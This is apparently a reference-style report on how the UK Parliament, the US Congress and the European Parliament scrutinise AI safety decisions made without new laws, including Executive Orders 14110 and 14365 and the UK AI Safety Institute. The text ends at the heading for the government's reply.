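# Parliamentary scrutiny of executive and non-statutory decisions on AI safety

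## How legislatures question decisions made without a new law

Parliamentary scrutiny is a legislature's examination of the government. Its members question ministers, take evidence from officials and outsiders, go through the accounts and publish what they find. Much of what governments have done about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has needed no new law. Since 2023 US presidents have directed federal agencies by executive order, a written instruction that a later president can revoke. British ministers have set up a body to test frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Companies have made public promises at a government's request. No legislature voted on these steps before they took effect. Legislators can still ask about them afterwards, but what they can find out or change depends on their powers, which differ a good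 deal between London, Washington and Brussels.

A bill goes through a long series of public stages before it becomes law. In Britain, MPs debate its principle, a committee examines it clause by clause, members propose amendments and force votes on them, and the House of Lords repeats most of this before the monarch assents. In the United States, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend it until they agree. In all three systems, opponents see the wording in advance and can try to change it. After a bill becomes law, legislatures review how it is carried out. US committees have had a legal duty since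 1946 to keep "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carry out the laws in their field, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

When a decision is made without a new law, nobody has to publish a draft, opponents have no bill to amend, and no vote records who supported it. Often nobody has to report back afterwards either. A statute can require a minister to report every year, but a company's pledge includes a reporting duty only if the company chose to add one.

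Ministers usually defend acting without a new law on grounds of speed. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, did so before MPs in December 2023, during the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. She said that a law takes about a year and that the next set of models was due within six months. She also thought that no country yet understood the risks well enough to legislate. The government had said in its white paper that it expected a law requiring existing regulators to have regard to its AI principles, and Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked her what harm a one-clause bill could do. Donelan answered that a bill on that point alone would be "very peculiar". Speed is a good reason to act before a law is ready, but it is harder to see how it rules out a one-clause bill.

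### Four kinds of decision

An executive decision is one that a president, minister or agency takes under general executive power or under powers delegated by an older law. A non-statutory decision is one that a government or company takes without relying on a specific act of the legislature. The two categories overlap.

Some decisions are orders made under general executive power. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told dozens of federal bodies to write guidance, study risks and appoint people to take charge of AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress voted on neither the order nor its revocation. British ministers use a similar general power when they create a body inside their own department, as Donelan did with the task force that became the AI Safety Institute.

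Some executive decisions made without a new law use powers delegated by an older one. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for a different purpose in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. A committee or court can therefore ask whether the act authorizes the requirement, a question that does not arise when a decision relies on no statute.

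Governments also make non-binding agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading companies agreed on pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Donelan called this a landmark, but no court could enforce it. Governments sometimes put such arrangements into a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that the parties do not intend to be legally binding.

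A government has the smallest role when a company makes a voluntary commitment at its request. Such a commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty written into it. Donelan told the MPs that she had asked the companies to publish their own safety policies, and that they had done so. The company decides what to promise and whether to keep the promise, and the minister can answer to Parliament only for making the request.

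### What counts as accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens complained that people used the word loosely for all kinds of good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition that an observer can check.

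Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include the possibility of consequences, since some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens includes it because he thinks this possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum never imposes any consequences. He defines consequences broadly, including fines, vetoes, calls for a minister's resignation, and the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. Auditors, for example, expose waste but usually cannot stop it, so they leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

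Company pledges can fail even this generous test. The safety policies of 2023 made the companies more transparent, but publishing them did not oblige any company to answer questions about them. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because publication does not by itself bring anyone before a forum. Consultation also fails his test, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability examines what somebody has already done.

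The definition also assumes an identifiable actor. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

### The United Kingdom

In the British system, Parliament questions the government almost entirely through ministers. By the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, whether or not a statute required it. MPs can therefore ask about a testing agreement with no legal force as freely as about an Act, though the minister largely decides how much to tell them.

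The easiest tool to use is the written question, which any MP or peer can put to a department and which usually brings an answer within a week or two, though the answer may contain little information. In March 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office for the timetable of new guidance on civil servants speaking in public. Six days later the minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), replied in *Civil Servants* that the work would be finished "in due course". An urgent question has more force. An MP applies to the Speaker, and if the Speaker finds the matter urgent and of public importance, a minister has to come to the chamber that day and take questions from all sides. The government chooses which minister to send. The exchange produces no documents and ends without a vote.

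Select committees, which are groups of parliamentarians from several parties, examine a department or subject in more depth by taking evidence and publishing reports. They choose their own inquiries, and Clerks of the House have confirmed that they may look at private companies as well as departments. They have the power to send for "persons, papers and records", but they usually cannot summon a member of either House or anyone who is overseas, as the Lords Constitution Committee pointed out in *The accountability of civil servants*. Ministers nearly always sit in one of the Houses, and most of the people who run frontier AI companies live in the United States, so a committee on AI can only invite most of the witnesses it would most like to hear.

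Ministers generally appear before select committees, but committees have to press them to do so. In July 2026 the chair of the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, wrote to the government about this. According to a summary of the *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee had struggled to get regular sessions with the home secretary. The chair expected each secretary of state to appear before the relevant committee at least three times a year.

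If a witness within reach refuses to attend, the committee can ask the whole House to order attendance. The Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* explains that the House can then find that a person who still refuses is in contempt, and formally admonish them. In theory the House can also fine and imprison, but John Benger, then Clerk of the House of Commons, and his colleague Mark Hutton told the Committee of Privileges in *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019) that the Commons had not fined anyone since about 1660 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. Hutton doubted that the police would now act on a warrant from the Speaker. Benger thought the vocabulary of summonses was misleading, because a summons meant only that the House would publish a criticism of those who stayed away.

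The test case was Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. He refused to appear before a Commons committee and told it that he was calling its bluff. The House admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was chief adviser to the prime minister.

Open defiance is rare, though. About 3,000 witnesses appear in a parliamentary session, and Benger counted only 11 or 12 summonses between 2007 and 2019. Hutton's view was that most people want to stay in good standing, and some need to be regarded as fit and proper persons. That pressure probably works on an AI company that wants government contracts or an easy relationship with regulators. It works poorly on people with little to lose, and the Committee of Privileges concluded that only legislation would deal with them. Its draft bill in *Privileges Committee publish further report on select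 committee powers following consultation* (2022) would have made ignoring a summons from the Speaker without reasonable excuse a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. In *Will they come when you do call for them?* (2021), Paul Evans, a former clerk of committees, had judged an earlier version narrow and apparently workable, if controversial. When the Committee's *Select Committees and Contempts* inquiry closed in May 2024, Parliament had passed no such law.

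Civil servants do attend, but they do not speak for themselves. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), known in Westminster as the Osmotherly Rules, says that officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. They should supply facts and explain policy, and as far as possible avoid discussing alternative policies or what they advised. If a committee asks for a named official, the minister will normally agree, but may offer somebody else or come in person. Even an official whom the House ordered to attend would remain under the minister's instructions. An official who privately thought a testing agreement too weak could therefore explain its terms to MPs but could not volunteer that opinion.

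The rules do allow some officials to answer more directly. Accounting officers, the senior officials in charge of a department's money, have a personal duty to account to the Public Accounts Committee, and the officials who run major government projects account for how they delivered them. Richard Vize notes in *Civil Service World* that Parliament has never endorsed the rules, which are the government's own document.

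Donelan's session in December 2023 is a typical example of what this kind of questioning produces. The MPs learned that about 120 of the department's roughly 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams. They also asked about a gap analysis, a study of which powers existing regulators lacked for dealing with AI, which the committee had recommended in an earlier report. Donelan said that the department had not done it as formally as that. Clark asked whether the department could share what it had. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, called the work a continuous process and said there might come a point at which it was appropriate to share more. The committee got explanations and could ask whatever it liked and publish its judgement, but it could not make the department produce the study. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, and it can reject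 every recommendation.

### The United States

Congress has stronger tools, and the majority party controls most of them. The Constitution does not expressly grant a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has long treated it as part of the power to make laws. A committee must stay within its own field and have a valid legislative purpose, but it need not have a bill in mind. The power covers private companies as well as agencies. An AI company that has broken no law may still have to explain a voluntary pledge to a committee that is considering whether to make the pledge a legal requirement.

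Most oversight is informal. Committee staff call agencies, ask for briefings and request documents, and often get them. At hearings, members question witnesses in public, frequently under oath. Committees can back these requests with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) compares who may issue one. Most committees in the House of Representatives let the chair, who belongs to the majority party, issue one alone, though many chairs must first consult or notify the ranking minority member, the senior member from the other party. The Energy and Commerce Committee's chair, for example, should consult 72 hours ahead where practicable. Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote of the committee.

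Congress depends on the other two branches of government to enforce its subpoenas. A chamber can refer a defiant witness for criminal contempt, but the executive branch then decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also sue, which leaves the matter to the courts and their timetable. Depending on prosecutors is most limiting when Congress investigates executive decisions on AI. If an official refuses to talk about a president's order, that president's Justice Department decides whether to charge the official. The president may also claim executive privilege, the right to keep some internal deliberations confidential, which a court can set aside if Congress shows enough need. A company that refuses to answer Congress does not automatically have this kind of protection from the executive branch.

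Members outside the majority can write letters to agencies, but whether agencies must answer is disputed. The Justice Department's 2017 opinion, *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, holds that only a chamber, a committee or its chair can conduct oversight, and that agencies may answer other members at their discretion. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican then chairing the Judiciary Committee, attacked the opinion although his own party held the White House. According to the National Law Review's *Grassley Defends Congressional Oversight*, he objected that it confused the power to force an answer with the power to ask for one, and that every member needs accurate information to do the job. He has a point about how Congress ought to work, but his argument does not give a member's letter legal force.

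*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) describes the tools that the minority party still has. It can invite some witnesses to hearings as of right, move for subpoenas, which the majority must then deal with, and use procedural delay in the Senate as leverage. It can also publish its own reports and hold unofficial hearings. Few of these tools can force an agency to hand over a document. Rapallo was responding to Democrats who saw no option between shutting Congress down and doing nothing.

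Members of either party can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study how agencies have carried out an executive order and report what went wrong. The GAO cannot make an agency adopt its recommendations, so any consequence has to come from Congress.

Congress can scrutinize executive decisions through its control of funding. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress can say what the money is for or forbid a particular use. The Congressional Research Service counts this among the most effective forms of oversight. However, a spending ban is itself a law, which the president can veto, and a company's pledge costs the Treasury nothing, so Congress has no funding to cut.

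Congress can also overturn executive decisions under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, and both chambers can then pass a resolution of disapproval, which senators cannot filibuster (delay by refusing to end debate). Once in force, the resolution cancels the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) puts the total so far at 43 rules: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. Each of those Congresses began just as the White House changed parties. This is to be expected, because the president must either sign the resolution or have a veto overridden, and presidents seldom help to strike down their own agencies' work.

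The Act covers agency rules broadly, including guidance that never went through public consultation, but it does not cover executive orders or other direct actions by the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2026), it also excludes rules "of particular applicability", which would seem to rule out its use against a measure aimed at one named AI company. When an agency has not submitted a document to Congress, a member can ask the GAO whether it counts as a rule. If the GAO finds that it does, the Senate will treat the publication of that opinion as opening the fast procedure. An agency that turns a president's order into general guidance may therefore expose the guidance, but not the order, to a vote.

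### The European Union

Members of the European Parliament mostly deal with the Commission, which the EU treaties require to answer their questions orally or in writing. Parliament's rules allow six weeks for an ordinary written answer and three for a priority one. Committees also invite commissioners, officials and companies to hearings, but they cannot compel companies to attend.

The European Parliament has more power over delegated acts, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law. A majority of all its members can block a delegated act within a fixed period, but Parliament cannot amend it. Parliament has much less power over implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Committees of national representatives do most of the checking of these acts, and Parliament can only pass a resolution stating that the Commission has exceeded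 its powers. The Commission must then review its draft but may keep it. Neither procedure covers ordinary guidelines, so Parliament's powers over an AI decision depend on the decision's legal form, as with the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission if two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of all members, are in favour. It seems very unlikely to do so over a dispute about model testing.

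### The six questions

The eight cases that follow come from these three systems, between 2023 and December 2026. The same six questions apply to each.

1. Who decided? The answer may be a president, a minister, an agency, a company or several of them together, and the person who announces a decision is not always the one who made it.
2. On what authority? It may be general executive power, an older law, an agreement, or only a company's word.
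3. Which forum examined it? A hearing before a committee counts, and so does a court case. An open letter counts only if somebody had to answer it.
4. What could that forum compel? This means what it could actually have enforced against that witness at that time, which for a Commons committee may be far less than its formal powers suggest.
5. What did it learn? Facts that were already public before the questioning started do not count for much.
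6. What changed? A minister may drop a policy, or a company publish a document, a week after a hearing and for quite different reasons, so the answer needs some evidence that the questioning had a part in it.

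## Congress and the presidential orders on AI, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covers hiring, privacy, civil rights and many other subjects, but Congress argued mostly about section 4.2, which concerns the companies that build the largest models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

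A company had to keep the government informed about what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous. Neil Chilson, a critic of the order, later told Congress that people at the time believed no existing model had reached the threshold. A company that planned to train a model above the threshold still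 had to report.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law on industrial supply, for the power to demand these reports. The order cites the act as a whole and does not name the section that allows such a demand. Biden was more careful about cloud companies. He told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring them to report foreign customers who trained large models, under a separate law that covers economic emergencies.

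Most of the order consists of tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on AI and the cybersecurity of financial institutions. Chilson counted 136 such tasks and ranked the order as the third longest in American history.

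### The Science Committee's letter

NIST announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In December, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST with concerns about how the institute would spend its research money. According to the press report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff had told committee staff on 2 November that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition and no public notice. A spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, said the members grew more concerned when NIST did not mention these plans at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

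In their letter, the members also questioned the quality of AI safety research. In a footnote, they cited a report by the think tank RAND on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

NIST staff had volunteered the main fact to the committee before it wrote its December letter. The letter could not oblige NIST to change its plans. Congress could do so through its control of funding, but in February 2024 six representatives instead asked the Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million to establish the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Three of them had signed the December letter, so they had evidently objected to the way NIST chose its researchers but still wanted the institute to exist.

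### The hearing on White House overreach

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee objected to the order itself. Nancy Mace, who chaired the technology subcommittee, opened a hearing on 21 March 2024 by calling the use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal". According to the transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), she relied on a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. They had told the Commerce Department a month earlier that the act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology.

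Chilson, who worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, made the legal case in the most detail. He said the act protects the country's ability to produce what it needs for defense and disaster recovery. He argued that the supply of AI was not under threat, because the United States led the world in it, and that the White House seemed more worried about too much AI than too little. Requiring companies to file reports would not increase production, he said, and a president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI. When Tim Burchett, a Republican, asked what goods the order required companies to produce, Chilson answered that they were documents full of sensitive commercial information.

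Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, defended Biden by criticizing Congress. He said it had passed 31 laws since the start of 2023, half of which named post offices. None of the 28 AI bills had become law, and he expected few or none would. He argued that a president has to act on urgent matters when Congress will not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, agreed and pointed out that the Defense Production Act supported only a small part of the order.

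Connolly's complaint about Congress was fair, but it did not answer Chilson. A president does not gain powers under a 1950 law because Congress is slow to pass a new one. The administration had a better argument in Section 705 of the act, which lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used it for compulsory surveys of defense suppliers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, told Burchett that he knew of no earlier use of the act to extract information. Critics could reply that the surveys helped the government plan production, while Biden wanted to know whether models were safe. The dispute therefore depended on how closely a demand for information has to relate to supply, and nobody at the hearing could give the government's view on that question.

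The subcommittee heard no officials. All four witnesses came from think tanks, three of them at the majority's invitation. William Timmons, a Republican, asked who had written the order and which outside groups had helped. Chilson did not know and suggested that an oversight committee should find out. Timmons also asked whether a chief executive could go to jail for failing to report. Turner Lee said that enforcement needed more clarification. Thierer said that the attorneys general had put similar questions to the Commerce Department and that he had seen no reply. Mace asked if the department had begun to use its new power. Chilson said he had "only heard" that some companies had received a request in mid-December.

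The committee could have called Commerce Department officials and subpoenaed them if they refused. Instead it took sworn testimony from people repeating what they had heard. The same day, the majority published the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), which concluded that the order was a clear example of executive overreach. A week later the White House issued the guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI that the order had called for. Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* noted that, despite the partisan rhetoric, everyone at the hearing agreed that Congress had failed to regulate AI.

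### The auditors' check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began an audit on its own authority in January 2024, questioned officials, reviewed the agencies' documents, and published the results that September. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 13 of the order's more than 100 requirements and rates all 13 as "fully implemented".

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rating meant only that an agency had done a task, even if late. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for getting AI products through security approval faster. It published the framework on 27 June and still got full marks. The White House budget office also got full marks for its instructions on how agencies should list their uses of AI, although the latest version was a draft. Some tasks required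 very little. A board that funds technology projects only had to consider giving priority to AI, and did so by discussing it at two meetings in November 2023.

GAO chose requirements that had clear products, fell due by the end of March 2024 and affected how the whole government managed AI or hired people to work on it. The requirement to collect reports from developers was also due by then, but it did not concern government-wide AI management or hiring, so it was not among the 13. The auditors therefore did not establish whether any company had sent the government a test result, a question Mace's witnesses had been unable to answer in March. Members of Congress did learn some things they could not easily have found out themselves, including that agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI-related jobs since Biden signed the order.

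GAO sent the report to Mace, Connolly and about 20 other members. The agencies had little to dispute, and two of the five that saw a draft sent technical comments. The order was revoked four months later.

### Revocation without a vote

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. According to a legal note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which would make it the 59th item on a list. Trump did not have to consult a committee, give Congress reasons or win a vote.

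The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from developers, along with every task that agencies had not yet finished, but it did not automatically undo their completed work. The government's personnel office, for instance, had allowed agencies to hire AI specialists by a faster route until the end of 2028. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The budget office then issued two new memoranda, which GAO describes as guidance on speeding up the government's use and purchase of AI.

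When Trump revoked the order, no court had ruled on whether the Defense Production Act supported its reporting duty, and afterward no court had a reason to. If Congress had put the duty into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to pass another statute to repeal it. Connolly had defended the order as a substitute for legislation, but it lasted less than 15 months.

### The order against state AI laws

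Congress failed to pass a general law on AI, but the states passed many of their own, and technology companies and the White House wanted Congress to override those state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Later attempts to pass a moratorium, which the White House supported, also failed, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026).

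On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose their share of some of the money left in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) gives the sum at stake as about $21 billion. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that would not promise to stop enforcing such laws. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

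Critics said Trump was using an order to do what Congress had refused to do by law. Past federal overrides of state rules, such as those on airline prices and car emissions, came from statutes passed by Congress. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with the new task force, which seeks the same uniformity through lawsuits and coordination inside the executive branch. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Some Republicans agreed, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, who said a national framework should come through Congress, where there is debate. In March 2024, House Republicans had said much the same about Biden's order.

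The criticism is only partly right. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws by statute, whereas Trump's order invalidates none of them. Each stays in force until a court strikes it down, a valid federal rule overrides it or the state repeals it. The funding condition comes closest to what the senators rejected, because their version of the moratorium also used broadband money to pressure states. The condition is also legally doubtful. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that Congress set up the broadband program, and that the executive has limited power to change the terms of federal grants on its own.

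Trump replied in the order's opening section that fifty sets of rules are hard on companies, especially new ones, and that some state laws unlawfully regulate business beyond the state's borders. He accepted that the administration must work with Congress on a national standard, and told his advisers to draft a bill that would leave state laws on child safety alone. Until there is such a standard, he said, the administration has to act against the worst state laws. On this view, the Justice Department is only asking judges to apply the Constitution and existing federal laws.

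This is a good answer for the lawsuits, since the attorney general needs no new law to argue that a state has violated the Constitution. It is less convincing for the grants, because the administration itself would decide which states to punish. The talk of acting "until" Congress does also ignores the Senate's vote five months earlier to reject a ten-year moratorium, although that vote did not commit senators to letting every state law stand.

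### What Congress and the courts have done since

Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending federal money on carrying it out, and he also filed it as an amendment to a spending package, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Justice Department still set up the task force on 9 January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its own proposals for a national standard in March. Members have since drafted several bills, including the bipartisan one described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December 2026.

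The Federal Trade Commission missed its March deadline. On 1 July its members voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the commission has no power to override state law. If the commission adopts the statement, Congress may be able to vote on it under the Congressional Review Act. That Act does not cover the presidential order itself.

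Colorado's law was the only one Trump named in the order. Passed in 2024, it required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The department argued that companies could comply only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Butler's group regretted the loss of many safety and testing requirements.

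It is hard to say how much of this was due to the order. Industry had attacked Colorado's law from the beginning, and the state had already delayed it. But the administration got much of what it wanted there without proving its case. In Utah it did not even sue. In February 2026 the White House sent a one-page memo against a bill by Fiefia that would have required frontier model developers to publish safety plans. The memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. Fiefia later withdrew the bill, though he plans to reintroduce it. Courts can review a lawsuit or a funding condition, but there is very little for them to review in a memo like this one, and only a legislature is likely to ask who wrote it and why.

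The order seems to have had less effect elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and Connecticut passed a broad law over the industry's objections. By the end of November, no court had endorsed the task force's arguments.

Congress will be better placed to question officials from January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which gives them the committee chairs and subpoena power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be. The new majorities could make the Justice and Commerce Departments explain how they chose their targets. To cancel the order by statute, they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. They are well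 short of two-thirds, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate.

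## The UK AI Security Institute, a safety body with no statute

Like Biden, the British government acted on AI safety in 2023 without a new law, but it set up a new organisation rather than instructing existing agencies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, began that year as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. During the Bletchley Park summit in November, the government announced that it was turning the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes this as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. MPs heard about it afterwards, when a minister told the Commons that the taskforce would "morph" into the institute, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) on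 Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

Calling the institute "permanent" meant only that ministers intended to keep it. No Act of Parliament created it or set its tasks, so a later minister could change or close it without a vote.

Donelan set out the plan in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which she presented to Parliament as a command paper, a government document that needs no vote. She gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. She argued that the government should test models because most testing took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. The institute would not be a regulator. Companies would share information voluntarily, and the institute would neither certify any model as safe nor take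 responsibility for decisions to release one.

Peers questioned Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, about the institute's budget on 28 November 2023 (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding put it at £100 million a year. Camrose thought it was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. He could not say how it was split between staff and computing, and offered to write with the details. He also did not know whether the institute employed any ethicists. Parliament approves DSIT's spending each year as part of the department's whole budget, so it funded the institute without voting on whether it should exist.

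### An agreement in place of a bill

The institute's access to unreleased models came from a promise that companies made at the Bletchley Park summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, described the promise to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later (*Oral evidence*, 8 November 2023). He said nine leading developers had agreed with the G7 countries and a few others to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

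Clifford argued that companies should not test their models alone, because they lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that a proper test requires and because they were under growing commercial pressure. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he doubted that it would wait as long next time.

Clifford also told the MPs that the institute's agreements with companies included "logging-free access", which meant that a company would not use the testers' questions in any future version of its model. He said governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company planned to let customers retrain a model for their own purposes, for example, the testers should be able to retrain it too. Clifford's appointment ended two days after he gave this evidence, so the MPs would have to ask somebody else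 whether the companies had kept to the agreements.

Ministers' main explanation for the lack of a bill was the need for speed. Camrose told the peers in November that those making AI policy needed to be able to adapt and decide quickly. He used the same argument to defend closing the AI Council, a group of outside advisers. He said its quarterly meetings had left officials always preparing for the next one or responding to the last.

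Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that there was no time for a bill. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually, but said the EU's equivalent of the institute would need two to three years to become fully functional, while Britain's could already evaluate models.

That head start does not explain why Parliament could not have legislated afterwards to guarantee the institute's access while testing continued. The government moved some way towards this view in February 2024, when it said it would consider binding requirements for the most powerful systems because voluntary measures would probably be inadequate to the risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

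### The demand for names

By then the institute had started testing, but it was unclear whether companies were giving it access to models before release. An MP asked Donelan in the Commons on 17 April 2024 which models it would test before release, and she did not confirm any. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given early access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The institute published test results for five models in May, all already publicly available.

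The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the institute in its last report before the 2024 general election, published on 28 May. It praised the institute's staff and said that the institute, although not a regulator, had played a decisive role in shaping British AI policy. But the committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models, although ministers had set it up to do so. If true, the committee wrote, this would undermine the institute's mission and public trust.

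The committee asked the next government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes as a result or had declined to make them when asked. It also asked the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. Greg Clark, the chair, repeated the call for names in the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

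The committee had questioned the secretary of state, a senior DSIT official and Clifford, but for the central fact it had to rely on a newspaper report whose accuracy it could not establish. Naming companies was still a sensible remedy. The Bletchley agreement carried no penalty, so embarrassment was one of the few consequences available, and Bovens would count it as a consequence.

The report also recorded that the institute holds no responsibility for release decisions. This complicates ministerial responsibility, because MPs can ask a minister whether the institute tested a model well, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, the minister can say that the company alone chose to release it. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, had told MPs that the government tested models partly because companies should not be marking their own homework. Under the arrangement he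 described, companies would still decide how to act on the test results.

### The government's reply

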